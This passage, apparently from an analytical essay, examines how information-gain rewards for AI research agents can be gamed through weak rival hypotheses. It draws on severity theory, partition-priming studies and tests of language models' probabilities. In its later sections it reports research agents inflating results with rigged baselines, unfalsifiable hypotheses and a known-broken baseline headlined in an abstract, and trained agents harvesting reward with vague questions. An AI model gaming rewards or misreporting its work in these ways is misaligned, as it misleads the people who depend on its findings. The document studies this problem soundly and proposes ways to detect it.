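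P(y | not-H) = Σ P(Hᵢ) × P(y | Hᵢ) / (1 − P(H))

The sum runs over all the alternatives to H, so the rivals and their credences return without being named. Suppose the yeast grows in experiment B and H1 passes. The severity of the test depends on what the catch-all contains:

| Alternatives to H1 | Probability of growth if H1 is false | Severity of the test |
|---|---|---|
| H2 only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
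| H2 with credence 0.495, S with 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| H2 and S with equal credence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| S only | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An agent that leaves out H2 can therefore report that H1 has passed a severe test. Popper's standard has the same difficulty, because what an "unenlightened" person expects depends on the theories they already hold. Popper concedes in a footnote to the same essay that classical physics could account for about half of Einstein's predicted shift.

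An agent can exploit a weak null in the same way as a list with only one weak rival. If S were the null, a single culture growing on sugar would have a p-value of 0.01 and an e-value of 5. A second such culture would bring the product of the e-values to 25, and H1 would count as validated. POPPER's relevance check should reject S, because yeast could live on sugar even if H1 were false.

A null hypothesis whose weakness is less obvious can go undetected. The second ZAP70 test was whether the gene's activity rises and falls with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. That could happen without any regulation if immune cells use both the gene and the pathway. Rejecting "no correlation" doesn't rule this out, and critics make a similar complaint about null hypotheses in published research. The benchmark is unlikely to reveal the problem, because shuffling the data also destroys correlations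 that have nothing to do with regulation.

### How severity theorists reply

In *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, Uchii illustrates the objection with a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. If she is guessing, she has a 50% chance of being right about each cup. Suppose the alternatives are that her chance is 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%, all equally probable. These average 50%, so one correct answer is equally probable whether or not she is guessing. Uchii wrongly claims the same for every possible result. Two correct answers in a row have a probability of 0.25 if she is guessing and 0.41 if she isn't. But the 0.41 still depends on which alternatives are included and how probable each is assumed to be.

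Mayo's answer, which Uchii quotes, is that the severity must be high against each alternative separately, not just on average. For experiment B, the lowest severity is 0.01, against H2, and adding S doesn't change it. As with scoring by the closest rival, the agent can still gain by leaving out H2. Uchii objects that Mayo's rule requires the investigator to know all the alternatives in advance.

Mayo (1997), in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error*, accepts that scientists have no complete list of theories, and argues that this is a problem for Bayesians, who would have to predict the future course of science to give the catch-all a likelihood. Mayo instead proposes breaking a large question into small ones whose negations are definite. For example, within the statistical model, the negation of "the mean is above 151" is "the mean is 151 or below", which can be stated without inventing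 a theory.

A test can sometimes exclude causes that nobody has listed. Around 1910, Jean Perrin studied Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. In Mayo's account, an outside cause such as vibration would push neighbouring particles in roughly the same direction, but they moved independently. This counts against any cause, known or unknown, that would move neighbours together, but not against causes that act on each particle separately.

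Mayo (2012), in *StatSci and PhilSci*, points out that a test which rules out chance doesn't discriminate between explanations of the effect. In the eclipse measurements, astronomers first asked whether the shift was larger than the 0.87 seconds of arc that Newton's theory allowed. They then had to find out whether the sun's gravity caused it, and at that stage they were naming rivals. Mayo describes how they tested many explanations that would have saved Newton's theory and rejected each one separately, though some fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did.

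*A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen and Sprenger, 2023) argues that specific and risky predictions are valuable because they raise the expected strength of the evidence. This is close to rewarding experiments that discriminate between rivals. Mayo replies that a researcher can get strong evidence by choosing a poor rival, such as the hypothesis that the mean is 100.

Mayo is right that beating one named rival is weak support for a hypothesis, however large the score. A test of a single hypothesis can also reject it when no better one is available. But the critics are right that an agent needs rival hypotheses to choose between experiments. To see that experiment A is more useful than experiment B for deciding whether H1 is true, the agent has to know that H2 also predicts growth on sugar.

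Rewarding severe tests would also give the agent a new way to cheat. Huang and colleagues did not reward their agents for validating hypotheses. An agent rewarded for this would gain by finding nulls that are easy to reject and that the relevance check wrongly accepts. When they removed the check, false positives rose from 8% to 34%, which suggests that error control depends heavily on it.

Designers could limit this by specifying in advance which errors to test for, instead of which rival theories. Mayo notes that investigators build up a list of common mistakes, such as confusing cause with effect or overlooking an outside factor. Such a list is easier to write than a list of theories because the same mistakes recur across investigations. With it, the agent would have had to check whether immune cells explain the ZAP70 correlation, but the list wouldn't supply H2 if nobody had thought of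 it.

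## Whether dividing a hypothesis into several should change the reward

Any reward based on a list of rivals needs a rule for what counts as one rival. An agent can list S, the hypothesis that the yeast cannot live on sugar, as one hypothesis or split it into two. A reward is partition dependent if it changes when the same possibilities are divided into more or fewer named hypotheses.

Whether dividing a hypothesis should change the reward depends on what the new hypotheses predict. They are copies if they predict the same result in every available experiment, and variants if they predict different results in at least one.

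### Copies that predict the same thing

Suppose an agent replaces a hypothesis of credence p with two copies, whose credences p′ and p″ add up to p. Expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy of the mixed prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. A hypothesis contributes to both terms only through its credence multiplied by some quantity L, which is the same for both copies (the likelihood of an outcome in one term and the entropy of the prediction in the other). The EIG therefore stays the same, because:

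p′ × L + p″ × L = p × L

Box and Hill's score doesn't change either. If D is the sum of the two divergences between the copies' prediction and that of another rival j, then:

p′ × pⱼ × D + p″ × pⱼ × D = p × pⱼ × D

The copies also form a new pair with each other, but the divergence between identical predictions is zero. Neither proof requires the copies to share the credence equally.

The proofs fail if every named hypothesis gets the same weight. Suppose experiment B is perfect, so that the yeast certainly grows under H1 and H2 and certainly doesn't under S. With S listed once, it has a third of the weight and the test's EIG is 0.918 bits. With S listed twice, its share rises to half and the EIG to 1 bit. Further copies lower the EIG again, because they make the no-growth result increasingly predictable. A reward that counts refuted rivals, by contrast, can keep growing with each added copy.

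| Reward for the perfect version of B | S listed once | Two copies of S | Ten copies of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG, copies share a credence of 1% | 0.081 bits | 0.081 bits | 0.081 bits |
| EIG, every name has equal weight | 0.918 bits | 1 bit | 0.650 bits |
| Hunter and Reiner | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| One point per refuted rival | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Copies can also mislead researchers who have no reward at stake. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of right and wrong answers. When the wrong answers to each type of problem followed two rules instead of one, accuracy in pairwise comparisons of answers rose from 47% to 79%. But the overall division of probability between right and wrong answers barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the wrong answers had only split their share between the two rules. The researchers had first treated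 the rise in accuracy as their main evidence, and they withdrew it when they measured the totals.

There is no good argument for rewarding copies. They add no possibility that an experiment could confirm or exclude.

### Variants that predict different things

Variants are harder to judge. Suppose H1 is that an enzyme breaks the caffeine down, and H2 is that one of eight pumps in the cell pushes it out. Each has credence 0.5. The agent divides H2 into eight equally likely variants, one for each pump, and proposes to measure which pump is most active. Each variant predicts that its own pump will be. Under H1 the pumps have nothing to do with caffeine, so any of the eight is equally likely to come first. (This example is invented too.)

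The chain rule for information shows what happens to the reward. Group the variants into families, here H1 and H2. The EIG over the full list is the entropy of the outcome minus the average entropy left for someone who knows the right variant. Adding and subtracting the average entropy left for someone who knows only the right family gives:

EIG over variants = (outcome entropy − entropy given the family) + (entropy given the family − entropy given the variant)

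The first bracket is the information about which family is right, and the second is information about details within a family. Neither can be negative, because knowing more never increases uncertainty on average. A finer list therefore never lowers the EIG, provided each family keeps its total credence.

The pump measurement has eight equally likely readings, so its entropy is 3 bits. Knowing the right family leaves the entropy at 3 bits, because H2 without further detail also allows any pump, so the first bracket is zero. Knowing the right variant leaves 3 bits under H1 and none under H2, an average of 1.5. The measurement therefore earns 1.5 bits, over twelve times as much as experiment A. If pump 5 comes first, the agent learns which pump matters under H2, but its credence in H1 is still 0.5.

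The agent could also divide H2 by facts that have nothing to do with yeast, such as the result of three coin tosses. One variant would be "H2 is true and the coins will land heads, heads, tails". Tossing the coins would then earn 1.5 bits, as much as measuring the pumps. If the agent divided H2 by the result of twenty tosses instead, tossing the coins would earn 10 bits.

Credence weighting doesn't prevent this, because the variants inherit their credence from a serious hypothesis. A cap on the total credence of unsupported additions doesn't help either, since the agent has added none. Scoring by the closest rival makes the problem worse if the variants replace H2 on the list. The pump measurement scores zero against H2 as a whole but infinity against each variant, because each variant rules out seven readings that H1 allows. An opponent would have to put the undivided H2 back on the list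 to return the score to zero.

Still, unlike the coin tosses, the pump measurement helps the agent choose its next experiment. Once the agent knows which pump is most active, it can disable that pump. The yeast will lose its resistance if H2 is true and keep it if H1 is true, so this second experiment shows which hypothesis is correct.

| Experiment | EIG over all nine hypotheses, in bits | EIG about H1 against H2, in bits |
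|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Find the most active pump | 1.5 | 0 |
| Disable a pump chosen at random | 0.337 | 0.066 |
| Find the most active pump, then disable it | 2.5 | 1 |

Details within a family can thus be worth rewarding, either because somebody wants to know them or because they make a later test possible. EIG over a finely divided list of hypotheses rewards them even when neither reason applies.

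### People's credences depend on how the list is divided

Sharing credence among copies of a hypothesis is easy in algebra, but harder if the number of hypotheses listed influences the person or model assigning the credences.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed that people's probability judgments depend on how a question divides the possibilities. Asking for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, and pulls answers towards 1/2. Describing the same event as "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday" suggests seven possibilities and pulls answers towards 1/7. The effect also appeared when people had some relevant knowledge. In one study, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and judged the chance of an offer. The median answer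 was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested one applicant among many.

These were small studies. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans, using updated questions. The effect sizes below are differences between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations.

| Event | Equal share suggested by each wording | Median answers | Effect size in 2025 | Effect size in 2003 |
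|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% or 14% | 24% and 15% | 0.25 | 0.55 (three items together) |
| Michigan wins a league of seven teams | 50% or 14% | 20% and 15% | 0.15 | as above |
| IBM's shares rise most out of 30 | 50% or 3% | 10% and 5% | 0.08 | as above |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 60% and 71% | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| The applicant gets the job | 50% or 10% | 70% and 50% | 0.40 | 0.47 |

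The IBM difference could easily be due to chance, and the Michigan lacrosse result passed only one of the two main statistical tests. A related study also failed to replicate. People chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a particular company's shares rose most. In the original 2003 study, 23% took the bet when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested thirty. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%.

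Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's online atlas of replications records it as mixed in its entry for *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. The weekday question is the most convincing item because the wording with more possibilities raised the answer, as the theory predicts. A general tendency to give lower numbers to longer lists couldn't explain that. The effect seems real but smaller than the first studies suggested, and less reliable for questions about shares.

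In the five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. They suggest that people start by giving each listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little.

Even a slight bias of this sort would matter for weak rivals. Suppose an assessor thinks S deserves a credence of 1% but moves only nine tenths of the way from equal shares to that figure. With H1, H2 and S on the list, the stated credence in S is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 33.3% = 4.2%. The ordinary version of experiment B then earns 0.21 bits and A earns 0.11, so the agent runs B, the useless test. If the agent splits S in two, each copy starts from a quarter instead of a third, and their combined credence is 5.9%. This raises the reward for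 B to 0.28 bits, even though the assessor is honest and the formula is the one that ignores copies.

### Tests on language models

Several studies from 2026 look for similar effects in language models, though none of them divides a scientific hypothesis. The closest is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), which examines Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. The study measures how far the odds between two existing options move when another option is added. Added options that received almost no probability still shifted the odds by 0.21 to 0.30 nats, and a shift of 0.3 nats can change a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. The favourite changed in only 5–6% of cases, so the shifts matter little to someone who wants only the top answer, but they can distort an EIG calculation, which uses every probability on the list.

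Adding a clone of an existing option shifted the odds by 0.61 nats. This needn't be a mistake, because if a clone takes half of its original's probability, the odds between the original and any other option should shift by 0.69 nats. The shifts caused by unrelated options are better evidence of a fault. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that Jev and two similar models give identical copies of a correct option different probabilities, partly depending on their position in the list. This is harmless for EIG as long as the copies' probabilities add up to the right total.

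The total is often wrong when software queries a model about each hypothesis separately. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave two models 160 problems, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Qwen3.8-27B's, read from the probability of its first word, added up to 0.71. An agent that split S would gain from a tendency like Jev's, because each new part would bring a little extra credence. It would tend to lose from a tendency like Qwen's. Designers therefore can't apply one correction to all models. They also can't assume that models share human biases, because people often give a hypothesis more credence when someone spells out its parts, and neither model did.

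*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models about ranges of share returns. In one especially bad case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 but gave the combined range 0.82. A gambler betting against such answers could be sure of winning 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model and 20 cents against the least. This guaranteed profit rose when the questions had more logical connections, and a list of hypotheses divided into families has many.

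The best recent models do much better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared seven models' direct estimates of an event's probability with the probabilities implied by their estimates for each possible hidden cause. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Some cheaper models were several times less consistent. All seven were nearly perfect on the simpler problems that stated every number. Errors grew when the evidence was only verbal or the event combined several linked claims, as often happens with rival scientific hypotheses. DeepSeek V4-Pro made some persistent errors even when it had every number. In the yeast example, even a gap of one or two points is enough to lift S from 1% past the 2% at which B overtakes A.

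### Merging hypotheses that predict alike

Software can merge hypotheses that make the same predictions for every permitted experiment. This removes copies from a list with equal weights, including the duplicate bees and tigers in Kriz and colleagues' list of animals. It also merges variants that differ only in their predictions about coin tosses, if the laboratory doesn't offer coin tosses as an experiment.

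Merging has to be reversible, since hypotheses that make the same predictions today may make different ones once the laboratory buys a new instrument. It also needs a tolerance. If the software merges only hypotheses whose predictions differ by less than 0.05, the agent can write a near-copy of S that differs by 0.06. A looser tolerance would merge the near-copy with S but might also merge serious rivals that differ by small, measurable amounts. Comparing hypotheses can also take a lot of computation, since a list as long as the inflation catalogue has tens of thousands of pairs to check for each experiment. Merging doesn't help with the pump variants, because they predict different readings.

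### Paying only for a question named in advance

Designers can instead name a question, such as "H1 or H2?", and reward only information about the answer. The software averages the predictions within each family, weighted by credence, and then calculates the EIG between families, which is the first bracket of the chain rule. The reward for Experiment A is still 0.119 bits, and the reward for the pump measurement and the coin tosses is zero.

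One drawback is that the agent loses the reward for a useful first step. If it compares single experiments, it would choose A over the pump measurement, even though measuring and then disabling the pump yields 1 bit and two runs of A yield only 0.22. Scoring plans of two experiments fixes this case but requires many more calculations. Designers could also name a second question, such as which pump matters, but they would have to foresee that that question will be useful.

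The agent can still influence a family's average prediction by adding variants. Suppose it adds a variant of H2 in which the yeast also cannot live on sugar. If the variants within H2 get equal weight, H2 gives growth in B a probability of only 0.5, and B earns 0.28 bits, just as if the agent had misstated H2's prediction. The credences within a family therefore need as much care as those between families. A new hypothesis that belongs to neither family, such as H3, earns nothing until someone changes the question.

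### Giving credence to families before members

An assessor can first divide the credence among families and then divide each family's share among its members. If the family "problems with sugar" has 1%, its members share that 1% however many of them the agent writes. In the inflation catalogue, the eight double-well entries would share the credence of one formula.

Somebody then has to decide what counts as a family, and dividing credence equally among families causes the same problem as dividing it equally among hypotheses. If H1, H2 and "problems with sugar" are three families with equal credence, S again has a credence of a third. An agent that can create families can also put a copy of S in a new one. The people who define the families must therefore be independent of the agent and give each family a considered credence.

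It isn't clear that estimating a whole family directly is more accurate than adding up estimates for its separate cases. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports that language models' estimates for a population often match human data better when software builds them from estimates for small subgroups. In Potash's tests, where the two methods disagreed strongly, adding up the cases was usually closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the direct answers had smaller errors for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Asking both ways is a useful check, because large disagreements were a sign of inaccurate answers in all seven models.

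If an assessor's bias follows a known pattern, asking twice can also correct it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* aims to reduce partition dependence, using a model that combines real support for an event with a prior belief. In the yeast example, S received 4.2% as one name and 5.9% as two. If adjustment is incomplete in the way assumed, this difference of about 1.7 points is one sixth of the weight on equal shares. The weight is therefore 10%, and removing its effect recovers the considered credence of 1%. The method doubles the number of questions, and it would give wrong corrections for a model that departs from the assumed pattern, as Jev and Qwen might. Asking for a range instead of a single number is simpler but less dependable. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) found that ranges also depend on the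 partition, although some people widened theirs to cover both ways of dividing the possibilities.

The agent can earn a reward for trivia even when the family credences are correct. If it divides H2 according to the outcomes of three coin tosses, H2 keeps its credence of 0.5, but the tosses still earn 1.5 bits when EIG is calculated over the full list. So designers who use families to set the credences also need to calculate the reward between families, or to approve each division that can earn a reward.

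## Whether researchers and language models write weak rivals in practice

The arithmetic shows that an agent could earn reward by writing weak rivals, but not that any agent does. Human researchers have a similar incentive, because they often choose what their own idea has to beat, and a win can bring them publications, grants or sales.

### Researchers who choose what they have to beat

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1967 that psychologists routinely test their theories against a rival they already know to be false. This rival is the null hypothesis that two traits are unrelated, or that two groups have exactly the same average. Meehl thought that almost every human trait is at least slightly related to almost every other. He cited data on 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota, covering 45 variables such as birth order, religion and liking for school. Of the possible pairs of variables,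 91% had a statistically significant relation.

Large samples make this worse. Suppose a worthless theory predicts that one group will score higher than another, and the groups really differ by a twentieth of a standard deviation, for reasons unrelated to the theory. With 100 people in each group, a standard test at the 5% level will support the theory about 3% of the time. With 50,000 in each group, the test will almost always detect the difference, so it will support the theory about half the time, when the predicted direction happens to be right. In physics, where theories often predict an exact number, better measurements make the test harder to pass.

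Meehl's argument explains why the usual null hypothesis is a weak rival. But psychologists mostly use it out of convention, so its use is little evidence that people pick weak rivals to win.

Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim counted weak comparisons in a 2024 review of papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. These papers usually claim that a trained model finds a solution faster than standard numerical software. McGreivy and Hakim considered a comparison fair if both methods were equally accurate or took equally long, and if the standard method was an efficient one for the problem. A rough model will look fast when compared with software that is computing a far more precise answer. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. The review doesn't give a rate for papers that didn't claim to beat one, and it can't show whether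 weak baselines came from ignorance of the best numerical methods or from a wish to look good.

Drug companies have a clearer financial stake. Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues (2000) examined 136 published randomised trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Of the commercially funded trials, 60% compared the new treatment with a placebo or no treatment, versus 21% of the others. The new treatment did better in 74% of the commercial trials and 47% of the others. Companies may have worked more often on problems with no standard treatment, so the difference doesn't prove that they looked for weak comparators.

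Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. Companies had paid for 33 of them, and the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of cases. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore favour different drugs, depending on who paid. Heres and colleagues listed the choice of doses among the possible causes. Testing a good drug at a poor dose weakens a serious rival, much as an agent can weaken H2 by misstating its predictions.

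### Straw men in scientific papers

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller-scale version of the same habit, the use of "X rather than Y" to set aside an alternative, Y. They called Y a straw man if no capable researcher in natural language processing (NLP) would hold or argue for it. For instance, one paper described its result as reflecting "clarity rather than circular validation", although no author would admit to circular validation.

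This definition is close to that of a weak rival, but people found it very hard to apply. Four coders judged the same 151 sentences and marked 42, 40, 12 and 7 straw men. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.27 between pairs of coders. GPT-6 models agreed with the human coders about as poorly as the coders agreed with each other.

In the study, two coders who had never judged annoyance marked straw men in an average of 34% of the sentences that one reader had found annoying, and in 18% of those the reader had found acceptable. The study does not estimate the overall share of straw men, because the researchers chose most of the sentences according to whether that reader had found them annoying. It also reports no trend in straw men.

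The researchers found that the phrase appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026. They also had a language model, GPT-6-sol, rate how each author presented the rejected alternative. The rating was negative for 42% of uses in 2019, 55% in 2026 and 73% in papers GPT-6-sol had written. Papers that three Claude models wrote from the titles and abstracts of human-signed papers were no more disparaging than the originals, so the harsher tone isn't common to all language models.

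Training may encourage models to use the phrase "rather than". Zamaraeva and colleagues tested four reward models, which are programs that score text during training. On average, all four scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with a neutral clause of similar length. But in Tülu 3 8B, an open model with a documented training history, the phrase was no more common in the final version than it was before the training stages that use preferences and rewards.

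All this evidence is about writing style. Nobody runs an experiment to refute the rejected alternative, and refuting it earns no information reward. The disagreement among coders is more relevant here, because several remedies depend on someone recognising a weak rival. The coder who found the most straw men found six times as many as the coder who found the fewest. A biologist would easily recognise S, the hypothesis that yeast cannot live on sugar, as a weak rival, but reviewers may disagree about less obvious cases.

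### Research agents that pick easy tests and weak baselines

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran controlled tests on two systems that carry out machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system had to choose 4 of 20 benchmarks, or standard test datasets, to test its own new method on. The researchers had invented all 20, and each required working out a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes. They made the datasets in five levels of difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. They also listed the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets.

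Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of these it took the first four on the list. It showed no preference for easy datasets. When the researchers removed the earlier scores, it still took the first four in 79.6% of runs. Choosing datasets by their position on the list is careless, but it wouldn't help the system win.

The AI Scientist v2, by contrast, favored easy benchmarks. Among the 350 research plans that named their benchmarks, 47.1% of the choices came from the easiest tier, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. Without the earlier scores, the figure was 18.0%, so the scores caused the preference for easy benchmarks.

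An easy benchmark is an easy test, like experiment B, not a weak rival. Earlier methods did well on the easy datasets, so a new method had a high score to beat there. An agent looking for weak rivals should have preferred the hard datasets, where earlier methods scored low. The experiment also can't show whether the system chose datasets because they were easy or because it associated high scores with good datasets.

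Luo and colleagues found clearer self-serving selection at a later stage, when each system selects which of its finished experiments to report. They took five experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. Both systems' internal scoring still favoured high test scores. Selecting experiments by test score inflates the reported result, because test data should be used only for a final check. Neither system had been trained on a discrimination reward, and newer agents may behave differently.

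Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They gave 100 research tasks, drawn from published papers, to each of eight combinations of language model and supporting software, for 800 runs in total. A separate AI agent then read each run's logs, code, data and reports and labelled the failures. Human experts also labelled 50 of the runs, and the agent's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.75.

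| Failure | Share of the 800 runs | Connection with weak rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Strong baselines or proper ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) are missing | 46.8% | The agent may have left out a strong rival |
| The agent's hypothesis could not fail | 44.6% | The opposing hypothesis never had a chance |
| The agent's review of its own work is not adversarial | 38.2% | The agent doesn't look for a strong rival |

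Hypotheses that could not fail turned up in 40 to 53 of the 100 runs for every combination, including those with stronger models. In one run, the agent's hypothesis was that a mixture of three technologies was an emerging field of research, not an established one. By its own criterion, the agent would reject this hypothesis only if more than half of the papers in its collection already combined all three technologies and the field had a stable core. The actual share was about 0.67%, so "an established field", defined that way, was a weak rival.

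In another run, an agent compared a simple forecasting model with an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. It gave the simple model recent values of the quantity being forecast but withheld them from the LSTM. The simple model's average error was 5.95% and the LSTM's was 48.79%, so the agent concluded that deep networks were unnecessary. The agent's own analysis had shown that the value from one hour earlier was the most useful predictor. The LSTM was a serious rival weakened by the way the comparison was set up, as in the antipsychotic trials.

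A third agent reported beating an LSTM baseline by 22.4%, although the LSTM had hardly learned anything. The agent wrote in its own review that the baseline was "almost certainly broken", but then opened its abstract with the 22.4% figure. Agents in this study found a serious flaw and left it uncorrected in 82.5% of runs.

Agents can also inherit a favoured hypothesis. In a historical task, one agent took its central claim from the paper behind the task. In its review, the agent checked whether the evidence proved cause and effect, but not whether the claim itself was right. It had listed other explanations, including the influence of funding and a much larger sample, but never used them to challenge the claim. The automatic grader gave it full marks. This is a single case. The 38.2% in the table covers a broader failure, so it isn't the rate at which agents accept inherited claims.

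Fei and colleagues treat their labels for missing baselines and weak self-review as less certain than labels based on concrete traces, such as code that contradicts a report. They also did not test human researchers on the same tasks. Still, their results are relevant to how easily training could produce weak rivals. Training can only reinforce behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, and rigged comparisons and hypotheses that cannot fail seem fairly common.

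### An agent trained to seek information

The studies of research agents, like the earlier finding that AutoDiscovery earned rewards for spurious surprises, concern systems whose language models nobody was training on the score. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, did train models on a reward for information. Their models help users whose requests leave out important details, so the model has to ask questions. The reward for a question depends on how much the user's answer changes what the model does next:

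reward = log P(next action | the answer) − log P(next action | "No information found")

The software averages this over the words, or parts of words, in the next action. If each one is three times as probable given the real answer as given the empty answer, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The model earns the information reward whenever an answer changes its next action, whether or not the answer helps with the task. Kong and colleagues therefore checked whether the reward went to vague questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", or to targeted ones, such as asking for an order number. The full method also rewards task success. The model attempts each task several times, and if the attempts differ widely in success, a formula called a gate reduces the weight of the information reward. The researchers compared this method with a version without the gate.

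| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the best-paid tenth of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Vague questions among the best-paid tenth of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for a vague question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, vague questions earned more reward than targeted ones, and conversations grew longer. This is the best evidence here that a trained agent can collect an information reward without gathering useful information. But the table has no figures for an untrained model, so the model may have asked vague questions before training. The shares also describe which turns earned the most reward, not how often the model asked each kind of question.

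The information reward did little on its own. For one of the two models, the average score over all the tests was 0.267 before training, 0.312 after training with the information reward alone and 0.455 after training with both rewards. For the other, training with the information reward alone lowered the score slightly. A gate that depends on success is also harder to build for science, where nobody may know for years whether the agent's theory is right.

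### The experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies trains an agent on a discrimination reward while the agent writes the rivals. Hartmann and colleagues' training on 20 Questions comes closest, because the model in training also supplied the candidate answers that determined its reward. But they didn't count weak candidates, and the update reinforced only the questions. An easy first step would be to repeat that training and count, at regular intervals, how many of the 15 candidates are absurd, such as plants when the category is animals.

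A full experiment could use simulated laboratories, where the researchers know the true mechanism and can calculate what any hypothesis predicts. For each task, specialists would write a reference list of serious hypotheses that the agent never sees. Because coders disagree so much, the researchers would define a weak rival by calculation. A rival could count as weak if existing records are at least 1,000 times less probable under it than under the best hypothesis on the reference list. Two records of yeast growing on sugar would put S well past that threshold, because each is 99 times less probable under S than under H1.

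Copies of one model would then train under different rewards, with the same number of training steps and the same laboratory budget. For each, the researchers would record the following:

- the share of weak rivals on the agent's lists
- the share of serious reference hypotheses that the agent leaves out
- the error in the probabilities that the agent states
- the reward that the agent earns
- the useful gain, meaning the expected information gain (EIG) of its chosen experiments over the reference list
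- how often its final hypothesis is correct

The clearest sign of the loophole would be the reward rising while the useful gain stays flat or falls. This happens in the yeast example when the agent adds S and switches from experiment A to experiment B.

| Source of the reward | Result that its supporters expect | Result that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals from a fixed list | Reward and useful gain rise together | Agents that write their own rivals find the true mechanism more often |
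| The agent's rivals, weighted by a separate model's credences | Weak rivals appear but earn almost nothing | The agent learns wordings that raise the separate model's credence in weak rivals |
| The closest rival, with an opponent adding to the list | Few serious hypotheses go missing | The opponent overlooks the same hypotheses as the agent |
| Severe tests without named rivals | False hypotheses usually fail | False hypotheses pass because the agent picks nulls that are easy to reject |

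The test would need two more groups for comparison. One would earn reward only for a correct final hypothesis. The other would write its own rivals, all weighted equally, so it could still earn reward by writing weak ones. Supporters of all four remedies expect weak rivals to become more common in this group.

The researchers should train the open group in two ways, one with updates that reinforce both the list and the choice of experiment, and one with updates that reinforce only the choice. If weak rivals become more common only with the first kind of update, the cause is that training rewards writing them. If they become more common with both kinds, the updates meant to improve the choice of experiment must also be changing the lists, since the same weights produce both the lists and the choices.

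Each version also needs several independent training runs, because a model may find the trick in some runs and not others. If the trick appeared in 30% of runs, there would be a 17% chance of not seeing it in five runs and about a 3% chance of not seeing it in ten. Ten open runs with no increase in weak rivals would suggest that the trick is uncommon for that model and that amount of training. Longer training would give the model more chances to find it.

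## Whether seeking disagreement beats choosing experiments at random

Even if all the rival hypotheses are genuine, rewarding experiments that discriminate between them is worthwhile only if it leads to better theories than a simpler policy would. The simplest policy is to choose experiments at random, and in some simulations this leads to better theories.

### Simulated scientists in an unknown world

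In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists trying to describe a world they know nothing about. The journal *Collective Intelligence* published the study in February 2026 under a slightly different title, but the figures below come from the preprint.

The simulated world consists of clusters of points, and each point is a case with several measurable properties. For example, a case could be a member of an alien species, with a height, weight, brain size and memory score. In an experiment, an agent sets one property, such as brain size, and the simulation draws the others from cases with that brain size. Each agent's theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses a case into a few numbers and reconstructs the case from them. A theory is better if its reconstructions are closer to the original cases.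 The agents update their theories after every observation and share observations or theories with one another.

Dubova and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing the next experiment. Agents that seek confirmation pick a past observation that their theory explains well and sample near it. Agents that seek falsification sample near one that their theory explains badly, and agents that seek disagreement sample near one on which their theory and a colleague's differ. Two strategies combine disagreement with one of the others. Agents that seek novelty look for cases unlike any they have seen, and the last group chooses at random. All the agents except the random ones started with 10 random observations and then chose at random 10% of the time.

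The researchers measured each theory's error on the data the agents had collected, and again on a representative sample of the whole world. They ran 9,060 simulations with different numbers of agents, clusters and properties. The table shows how much each strategy's average error differed from that of random choice, so a negative number means a smaller error.

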